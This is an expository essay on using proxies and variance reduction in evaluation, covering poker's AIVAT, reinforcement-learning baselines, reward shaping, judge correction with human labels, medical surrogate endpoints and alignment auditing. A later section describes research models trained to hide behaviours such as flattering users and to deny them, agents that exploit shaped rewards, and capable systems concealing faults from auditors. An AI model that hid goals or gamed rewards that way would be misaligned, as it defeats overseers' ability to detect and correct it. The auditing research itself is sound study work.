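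Someone who chooses the value function after seeing the hands can change who appears to have won. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, fitted value functions to 10,000 published hands of six-player poker between human professionals and the program Pluribus, then used them to correct the results of those same hands. When they fitted one to make the corrected results as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By changing the value function, they could also produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

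The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes a value function that doesn't depend on the cards it corrects for. Kim and Sandholm fit value functions in a way that breaks this assumption, and they recommend freezing the value function before anyone sees the evaluation data. According to *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), the estimate also stays unbiased if the value function keeps learning during an evaluation, as long as it learns only from earlier hands.

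A value function that leaves the average unchanged can still make the estimate noisier. Before any correction, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. Its developers, who knew the probabilities with which it chose its actions, used AIVAT to estimate a win of 4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm didn't have those probabilities and could correct only for the cards. With a value function trained on 1,000 hands at a time, they got a standard error of 9.9, worse than with no correction. Giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain reduced the standard error to 7.5, but may have introduced a bias, which they estimate at 0.3.

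Lower variance also helps less when an evaluator wants a strict guarantee. Across 15 poker agents based on language models, Li and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. They then counted the hands needed to reach a fixed precision while checking the results continuously. Raw results needed 74 times as many hands as corrected ones under a method that relies on the observed scatter and is valid for large samples, but only 1.37 times as many under a method whose guarantee holds at any sample size. The stricter method has to allow for the largest possible win or loss, which stays large however consistent the results have been. The same difficulty would arise for any system whose worst failure is far worse than anything in its record.

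### Baselines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try responses, giving each a numerical reward, and making the well-rewarded ones more likely. A common way to do this is to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the average reward rises fastest. Each sampled response y to a prompt x contributes

R × ∇log π(y|x)

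where R is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this response, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response more likely. The average over many responses is the true gradient, but single contributions scatter widely.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so raising some must lower others, and ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over the model's own responses. Subtracting b × ∇log π(y|x) therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. This is the control variate formula again, with ∇log π(y|x) as X and the baseline as β.

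Suppose a model chooses answer A, worth 11 points, or answer B, worth 10, with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of A. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 5.5 to the gradient estimate and a sample of B contributes −5. The average is 0.25, a slight push towards A, but an estimate from a few samples could easily have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the points changes the contributions to 0.5 × 0.5 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) for B. Both are 0.25, so every sample now equals the average.

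To leave the average gradient unchanged, a baseline must not depend on the response it adjusts, given the prompt, according to Han and Hu (2026) in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Developers of language models often sample a group of responses to the same prompt and use the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. Some methods use the average of the whole group instead. That baseline depends partly on the response itself, but the only effect is to shrink every gradient by the same known factor, which a larger step size can offset. Other kinds of dependence bias the gradient and can lead training to a worse model, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026). If the baseline equaled the response's own reward, every contribution would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

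Common shortcuts can also break the guarantee. The software that generates responses often differs slightly from the model in training, so developers reweight the responses to compensate, then cap the largest weights to limit the variance. Han and Hu show that with capped weights, the term that multiplies the baseline no longer averages to zero, so adding the same constant to every reward changes the average gradient.

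A baseline computed as a group average is noisy when the group is small. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that for a task the model solves half the time, the baseline has a standard error of 0.19 with 8 responses and 0.13 with 16. If the model solves a task only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. In those groups, every reward equals the baseline, so they contribute nothing to training.

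### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

When success is that rare, developers may want to reward progress along the way, but carelessly chosen rewards can change what the model learns to do. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent received extra reward while learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

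Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state looks. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below one. Adding F leaves the best possible behaviour the same, even if the potentials are poor guesses.

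Suppose an agent must repair a program in three steps: find the cause of a fault, write a repair, and submit it. A working repair earns 10 points at the end, and γ is 1. The designer sets the potential to 1 at the start, 4 once the agent has found the cause, 7 once it has written a repair, and 0 after submission.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 1 | 4 | +3 |
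| Write the repair | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Submit it | 7 | 0 | −7 |

The extra rewards add up to (4 − 1) + (7 − 4) + (0 − 7) = −1. This is a telescoping sum, in which the 4s and 7s cancel and leave only the starting potential, with a minus sign. An agent that finds the cause, loses track of it and finds it again receives +3, −3, +3, +3 and −7, which also add up to −1. One that gives up after finding the cause receives +3 and −4. The extra rewards have the same total on every route, so a working repair is still worth exactly 10 points more than a failure. When γ is below one, the terms still cancel once each reward is discounted. Single steps around a loop can then earn a positive extra reward, but as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, looping can't raise the agent's total.

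The extra rewards help because they arrive early, when the agent can connect them to what it has just done. They also act as a baseline. From any state onwards, the extra rewards add up to minus that state's potential, so if training scores an action by all the reward that follows it, the potential is subtracted from the outcome.

The large penalty on the last step is needed because, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, tasks that end must have a potential of zero in every final state. Without the −7, an agent that submitted a worthless repair would keep 6 points for appearing to make progress.

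A bonus that the agent can collect only once rules out loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route is best. Suppose a working repair earns 10 points, and the agent gets 3 more for finding the cause, which it never has to give back. Finding the cause first leads to a working repair 60% of the time, while rewriting the whole component without a diagnosis works 80% of the time. With the bonus, the first route is worth 9 points on average and the second 8, so training favours the less reliable method.

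The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, and a real training run may stop well short of it. *TACO* (2026) applies potential differences to language models that use tools, but its training method rescales rewards within groups and applies them to whole attempts instead of single steps. The paper therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, not as a guarantee of the result. Many systems that score reasoning steps don't use potential differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

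### Correcting an automated judge with human labels

A deck of cards has known probabilities, and so do a model's own responses. Most evaluations of language models have nothing comparable. But an evaluator can learn the average of a cheap measurement almost exactly by taking it many times. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of this. A cheap automated judge, often another language model, scores a large number of responses, and humans label a small random sample that the judge also scores. The estimated failure rate is

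judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

The bracket estimates the judge's bias, and adding it removes that bias on average, however poor the judge is.

Suppose humans label 1,000 responses and find 50 failures. The judge catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 15 harmless responses, so it flags 6.0% of the sample, compared with the humans' 5.0%. The judge then flags 6.2% of another 20,000 responses that no human reads. The combined estimate is 6.2% + (5.0% − 6.0%) = 5.2%.

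The judge's estimate of 6.2% has a standard error of only 0.17 percentage points, but it is about one point too high, and scoring more responses would not change that. The estimate from human labels alone is unbiased but has a standard error of 0.69 points. Combining the two keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers the standard error to 0.48 points. Without the judge, humans would have to label about 2,100 responses to reach the same standard error.

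The formula gives the judge full weight (β = 1). A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data. In this example the best weight is about 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 0.42 points and makes the 1,000 human labels as informative as about 2,700 would be without the judge. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the best weight would be zero, and paying for the judge would not improve the estimate.

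The human sample has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. If people checked only the responses that the judge flags, they would have less work but would find only its false alarms and none of its misses. In the example, they would confirm three quarters of the flags and put the failure rate at about 4.7%.

Strict random sampling is often inconvenient. For example, companies that rank language models by human preference would like to show people the pairs of models that are hardest to separate, but those pairs depend on the votes so far. Most earlier methods of this kind assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference so that evaluators can combine automated predictions with human votes while still changing which pairs to compare.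 The method's uncertainty estimates stay valid even if the statistical model of people's preferences is wrong.

### When the labelled sample contains no failures

All these corrections require either a known expectation or some true outcomes, and for serious failures of AI systems we usually have neither. Nobody can calculate the probability that a model will sabotage a task the way they can calculate the chance of drawing an ace, so people have to determine the true outcomes by examining what the model did.

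Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a serious failure that the judge never detects. A random sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the humans and the judge both find no failures in the sample, so the estimated bias is zero. The judge also finds none in a million further responses. The formula then gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero, although about a hundred of those responses contain the failure.

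If humans label 1,000 responses and find no failures, the rule of three implies only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which is thirty times the true rate. The judge's million verdicts don't tighten that bound, because they would be the same whatever the failure rate was. Humans would have to label about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures.

Evaluators can find more failures by labelling more of the responses that look suspicious and giving each one less weight in the average to compensate. This works only if the judge's scores are at least slightly worse for responses that contain the failure, since otherwise failures are no easier to find among the suspicious responses than anywhere else.

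## When a substitute can stand in for the outcome

An evaluator who can't use labelled outcomes to correct a proxy has to choose between the raw outcome record, which is noisy, and the proxy, which remains biased. The better choice depends on how much data there is.

### The break-even point

Averaging n independent outcomes gives an average squared error of V/n, where V is the variance of a single outcome. Averaging n surrogate measurements, each with variance v and bias b, gives v/n + b². The surrogate is more accurate when v/n + b² is less than V/n, which rearranges to

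n < (V − v)/b²

Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate has a standard deviation of 0.05, as with even-money bets and closing line value. If the surrogate's bias is 0.01, the break-even point is (1 − 0.0025)/0.0001, or 9,975 observations. Doubling the bias cuts this to about 2,500, and a bias of 0.1 cuts it to about 100. Removing the surrogate's variance completely would move the break-even point only from 9,975 to 10,000, so once a surrogate is much steadier than the outcome, further work should go into reducing its bias.

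Using the formula requires knowing b, which takes many outcomes to estimate. After 9,975 observations, the outcome average has a standard error of about 0.01, the same size as the bias, so a gap that large between the two averages could easily be due to chance. The bias reaches two standard errors only after about 40,000 outcomes, so someone who waits for clear evidence against the surrogate will keep using it for about four times as long as they should.

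A constant bias doesn't affect a comparison. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms too high still show which of two diets works better, because the error cancels. But if one diet also changes how much water people retain, the difference in weight no longer matches the difference in fat lost. Medical researchers mostly compare treatments, so they have focused on whether a treatment changes the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome.

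### Prentice's criterion

In medicine, the outcome is called the true endpoint, and a proxy that replaces it is a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out how Prentice turned this definition into conditions that researchers can check. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture all of the treatment's influence on the outcome. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment group, the condition about the treatment's influence is

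P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's criterion requires that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. Prentice stated this for the hazard rate, the risk of the event at each moment among patients who have not yet had it.

If the condition holds, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged in both groups can't affect the outcome, because it can do so only through the surrogate. Inferring that a treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the outcome requires a further assumption. A drug might raise the surrogate in some patients and lower it in others, with effects on the outcome that cancel. Prentice therefore also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

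Few surrogates are likely to meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, since most drugs do more than one thing in the body. Checking it also takes a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, which is the expense the surrogate was meant to avoid. A surrogate that meets the standard for one drug may fail for the next if the new drug works differently.

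Correlation is much easier to establish, but it isn't enough. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation within each group of a trial doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Suppose untreated patients survive for exactly as many months as their score on a blood test, while patients on a drug survive for five months less than their score. The correlation is 1 in both groups, but if the drug raises the average score from 20 to 23, average survival falls from 20 months to 18. Prentice's condition fails here because two patients with the same score have different prospects if only one takes the drug.

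### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths. American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disturbance. By then, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had linked it to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

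Patients could enter the trial between six days and two years after a heart attack if a portable monitor recorded at least six extra beats an hour and these caused mild symptoms or none. Before the main comparison, doctors gave patients the drugs openly to find one that suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose arrhythmia fell by 80–90% were randomised, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary of the trial. Half of them then received the drug that had suppressed their extra beats, and the other half received a placebo. The trial was a favourable test of the proxy, because each patient on a drug had already shown a large improvement in it.

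In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reported, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The causes were as follows:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
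| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a difference of about four standard errors. At the placebo rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs apparently killed around 37 people in the trial.

Fainting, repeat heart attacks, heart failure and non-fatal episodes of rapid heartbeat were about equally common in both groups. A trial that counted only extra beats would have recorded a success, and counting these milder events as well would not have revealed the harm. The investigators could not explain why the drugs increased deaths.

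The investigators continued to study moricizine in a second trial, but they stopped that one early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a report on both trials, explains that too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and that there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in the trial but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial shows that suppressing extra beats is a bad surrogate for survival in people who have had a heart attack and take these drugs. Finding out whether it is equally bad in other patients requires data on their outcomes.

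### The surrogate paradox

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) formally defines the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises the surrogate on average, and raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. All three relationships are causal, so the paradox doesn't come from mistaking correlation for causation.

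A harmful side effect can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. The paradox can also arise when a treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose every patient starts with the same score on a blood test, where higher is better, and a drug raises the score in most patients but lowers it in a vulnerable minority, for whom the score matters more. The drug can then raise the average score while worsening the average outcome.

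| Patients | Share | Drug's effect on score | Survival gained per extra point | Drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 90% | +1 | 1 day | +1 day |
| Vulnerable | 10% | −2 | 10 days | −20 days |
| Average | | +0.7 | 1.9 days | −1.1 days |

The drug shortens survival by 1.1 days, because the patients who lose points are the ones whose survival depends most on them. A researcher who knew only the averages would multiply 0.7 points by 1.9 days per point and predict a gain of about 1.3 days.

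*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- Within each group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that at every level at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

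The drug in the table breaks the condition on the distribution because it pushes some patients below the score at which everyone started. Researchers who looked at the spread of scores would notice this, even without data on survival. The extra deaths in the arrhythmia trial suggest that the last condition failed, since treated patients died more often although treatment had suppressed their extra beats. Surrogate data alone can never reveal that kind of failure, so a researcher who has no outcomes for a new treatment has to assume that the treatment does no harm by another route.

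Researchers have since tried to measure how far the assumptions can be relaxed. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of individuals who could be harmed despite a favourable surrogate, and work by Hsiao and colleagues on what happens when a relationship found in one study only partly carries over to another.

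The more direct approach is to compare many treatments using past trials. Researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then check whether the two effects are correlated across trials. In cancer research, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually predict which patients will do well but much less often predict which treatments will work. This can happen because treatments also affect the outcome directly, because another factor affects both measures, or because doctors change a patient's treatment in response to the surrogate.

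### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies have far more trials to compare than cancer researchers do. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The outcome it cares about, such as whether people still subscribe a year later, moves slowly and barely responds to any single change, so companies judge most tests by a proxy such as clicks.

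Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 past tests of a recommendation system to choose one. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. Noise is the variance in the measured proxy effect due to chance within a test, and signal is how much the true proxy effect varies from test to test.

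Because noise shrinks as tests get larger, the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose that in a test with a million users, proxy A has r = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while proxy B has r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44. A's quality is 0.9/3, or 0.30, and B's is 0.5/1.2, or 0.42, so B is better despite its lower r. With 16 million users, both ratios fall to a sixteenth of their previous values. A's quality rises to 0.73 and B's only to 0.49, so A is better. Bias likewise matters more in the break-even formula as data accumulates.

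A company can't estimate r just by correlating the measured effects from past tests, because the two measurements share noise. If the treatment group happens to contain unusually keen users, their clicks and long-term use will both be high, and the two will appear to agree. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulate tests in which the true correlation is 0.2, but with the shared noise they add, the raw correlation would be about 0.53. They remove the shared noise with a statistical model that separates chance variation within tests from real variation between them.

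Their best proxy, a weighted combination of simpler ones, reached a quality of 0.30 on tests they had not used to build it. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a proxy of quality ρ gets the direction of an effect right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 60% at ρ = 0.30. Many of the errors would involve changes that have little effect either way, but 60% is still low for a proxy built from hundreds of experiments.

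Netflix has used similar methods. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers compared a new proxy with the existing one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the proxy would be used for. The new proxy did better, and Netflix went on to compute it for 257 tests. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), from the video platform ShareChat, proposes using past tests to count how often a metric gives a false alarm, misses a real effect or gets its direction wrong.

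A company that can measure the outcome, even roughly, can combine it with a proxy instead of choosing between them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives the best weighted average of the two for a test of a given size. In 15 Netflix tests, the proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. The best blend put all the weight on clicks in tests with fewer than about two million users per group, 52% at five million, and about 10% at 25 million. The blend had higher expected returns than either measure alone at every size.

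Chou's simulations also show that a company relying on a proxy alone can become more likely to approve a useless change as its tests grow. Suppose a change makes people click more but has no effect on plays. In a small test, its effect on clicks might equal one standard error, and the company would approve the change about a quarter of the time. With 25 times as many users, the effect would equal five standard errors, and the company would approve the change almost every time.

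All of this depends on past tests in which someone measured both the proxy and the outcome. It also assumes that the next test will resemble the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption and warn that their method may fail when conditions change quickly. The assumption is most plausible for a company that makes small changes to the same product year after year.

### What selecting on a proxy costs

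Companies run tests in order to pick winners, and picking winners adds a further error. Suppose we express the true score and the proxy score of each candidate in standard units, meaning the number of standard deviations above average. In the simplest model, where both follow a joint (bivariate) normal distribution with correlation ρ,

true score = ρ × proxy score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise averages zero and is independent of the proxy, so a candidate's expected true score is its proxy score times ρ, the proxy's quality. If ρ is 0.30, a product change that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected true effect 0.6 standard deviations above average.

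The harder we select on a proxy, the further the winner's true score falls below its proxy score, on average. The highest of 100 proxy scores averages about 2.5. If ρ is 0.5, the winner's expected true score is 1.25, half of what a perfect measure would have found, and there is about a 7% chance that the winner is worse than an average candidate. With 10,000 candidates, the top proxy score averages about 3.85 and the winner's expected true score is about 1.9. The shortfall grows from 1.25 to 1.9, but the expected true score is still higher than with 100 candidates. In this model, selecting harder on a positively correlated proxy never lowers the expected true score. Harder selection can lower it only if the relationship breaks down at high scores, as can happen when developers train a model on the proxy.

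A proxy that works well for rejecting poor candidates may be nearly useless for ranking the finalists, because selecting on the proxy leaves candidates whose scores differ little. If ρ is 0.5 among all candidates, it falls to about 0.23 among the 10% with the highest proxy scores.

Anyone who knows ρ can allow for these effects by multiplying the winner's score by it. But estimating ρ requires past outcomes, and some of the most important uses of proxies have none.

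### Is a flawed metric better than none?

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is one of these cases. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't safe to test an advanced system by deploying it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the system they care about. In most fields, later experience exposes mistakes in such judgements, but in alignment the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

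Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute also warn against relying on the number of tests, because tests that share assumptions can share errors. If the errors of ten tests have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging the tests leaves 55% of the error variance of a single test, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

Alignment researchers disagree about what to do in this position. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed a shared measure of progress for alignment auditing, which means investigating AI systems for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Researchers would train models to have known flaws, let an AI agent investigate them, and judge a new auditing tool by whether it helps the agent find the flaws more often. Marks, who works at Anthropic, argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't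 know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and a few influential people decide what counts as progress.

Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Ngo thinks the most important scientific advances introduce new ways of thinking that nobody could have scored in advance. If physicists had chosen a metric after Galileo and optimised it, they would have missed most of what followed. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and thinks it is appropriate for them to be unsure what to work on in a field this confusing.

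Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that critics should judge the particular metric proposed on its merits. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone can yet design a good one. The proposed metric would replace a senior researcher's opinion of a project, which is also a noisy and biased proxy. Ngo trusts that opinion more than Marks does, but neither has a record of past outcomes that could show which proxy correlates better with real progress.

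In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the most dangerous systems. Questioning current models works well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but it may not work on a more capable system. Fabien Roger expected most tools either to solve a test model or to fail on it completely, which would make building good test models more valuable than measuring small improvements. Marks agreed that building them was the hard part and estimated that an early test model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work.

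Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, have since built a larger version of the measure in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. Their investigating agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which automatically generates many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered it to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have.

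These results partly support both sides. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested on their own didn't help the agent, which often failed to use them or misread what they found. The new metric exposed this problem, which would have misled a developer who relied on the cheaper stand-alone tests. But the results depended heavily on how the test models had been trained. On the hardest group of models, nine of twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since nobody knows which group future systems will resemble, a high average score could create false confidence, much as Greenblatt feared.

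A 2026 essay, *Playing in the dark*, casts doubt on interim signals in general. It compares making AI go well to poker, where luck outweighs skill over fewer than about 100,000 hands, except that humanity gets only one hand. During the Vietnam War, American officials tracked casualties, air sorties and kill ratios, which improved while the United States was losing the war. The essay concludes that apparent success or failure is weak evidence of whether an approach is working, and that funders should support a wide range of ideas, including ones that look unpromising.

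The poker comparison is weaker than it looks, because analysts can measure a player's skill with far fewer hands by subtracting the luck of the cards. A noisy outcome makes a poor proxy hard to recognise, but doesn't by itself make every proxy for skill poor. The Vietnam example illustrates this difficulty better, because there was no comparison group against which to check whether the numbers had stopped tracking the outcome, as they had.

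The case for spreading money also depends on how well the signals predict long-run success. If the correlation is 0.1, the most promising of 100 projects is expected to be only 0.25 standard deviations better than average, so a funder loses little by passing it over. At a correlation of 0.5, it is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations better, and a funder who ignores the signals loses much more. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the signals more seriously, arguing that on several measures models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

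Marks has suggested testing auditing agents on released models that turned out to have faults their developers had missed, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being too eager to please. Researchers could check whether an agent finds those faults without being told about them, and whether the tools that do well on artificial test models also do well on these. This would give alignment auditing a small set of real past outcomes, like the much larger set Netflix has. But the set would include only faults that someone eventually noticed, and Greenblatt worries most about faults that a capable system manages to hide.

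## Rewarding each step of reasoning

Alignment researchers struggle to check their proxies because the outcomes are rare. The problem is easier to study in mathematics, where a program can quickly compare a model's final answer with the known one. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out steps before the answer. In outcome supervision, the training feedback depends only on the final answer, while in process supervision each step gets its own feedback, which serves as a proxy for how the whole solution will turn out.

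### The credit problem

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the answer. The answer is then right about 35% of the time, and a wrong answer raises the probability that any particular step was wrong from 10% to only about 15%. With 30 steps, 96% of answers are wrong, and a wrong answer raises the probability for each step from 10% to just 10.4%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more failure adds little information.

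Luck in later steps also hides the value of a good step. Suppose a step raises the chance of finishing correctly from 50% to 60%. By the square-root law, it takes about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Subtracting a baseline reduces the scatter, but every step in a solution still receives the same credit. Someone who can recognise a good step needs to read it only once, but poor judgement introduces a bias.

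### How developers build a process reward model

An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and predicts the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question and the steps so far and predicts whether the latest step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both and notes that labels for single steps are hard to obtain.

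The most direct way to get step labels is to have people label the steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a model solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, so even these labels contain some error.

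Most of the solutions the labelers saw had wrong answers but high scores from the latest version of the PRM. The PRM had evidently missed a mistake in each of these, so their labels were more informative. In a smaller experiment, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this method to achieve the same result.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to compare whole solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 0.30 reduces the score to 0.25. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67, so the method slightly favours short solutions.

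Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate a step's quality by sampling. They cut off a solution after the step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that create training labels this way, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM.

If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the estimated value of the step is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/8), or about 0.15. An exact 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. If only 4 of 8 continuations succeed after the next step, the estimate falls by 0.25, but the standard error of that difference is 0.23, so the step may have done no harm. Reducing the standard error of one step's value to 0.05 requires 75 continuations, or 1,500 for a 20-step solution.

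OmegaPRM reduces this computation by using binary search to find the first error, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In a wrong solution of 16 steps, the search might start by checking continuations from step 8. If some reach the correct answer, it moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. Halving the range each time finds the error in four checks instead of 16.

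A step's value measures the chance of finishing correctly from that step, not whether the step is valid. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 but usually corrects the error later, most continuations still succeed. Most continuations can also fail after a valid step, if it begins a method that the model can't reliably complete. The value also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model recovers from more mistakes. Sampling more continuations reduces the variance but doesn't remove this bias.

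Some methods accept a step if any continuation from it succeeds. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that a correct ending doesn't prove the step was correct. With eight continuations, a step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time has a 34% chance of passing.

Fan and colleagues also compared PRMs on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.5 when trained on OpenAI's human labels and 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels. The two sets of labels cover different solutions, so the sampling method may not explain the whole gap.

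Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when developers use step values as rewards, maximising their sum can lead a model to a worse strategy, even if the values are exact. Suppose a problem has two routes of two steps each, and the model that writes the continuations succeeds 60% of the time from the start.

| Route | Value after step 1 | Value after the best step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of changes in value |
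|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Route B has a low value after its first step because the sampling model usually chooses a poor second step. A model that learned the right second step would always succeed on route B. Route A still has the higher sum of values, though it succeeds only 80% of the time. Rewarding each step for the change in value fixes this, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do with potential-based rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that this works whichever model supplies the continuations.

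### Early experiments on answers and reasoning

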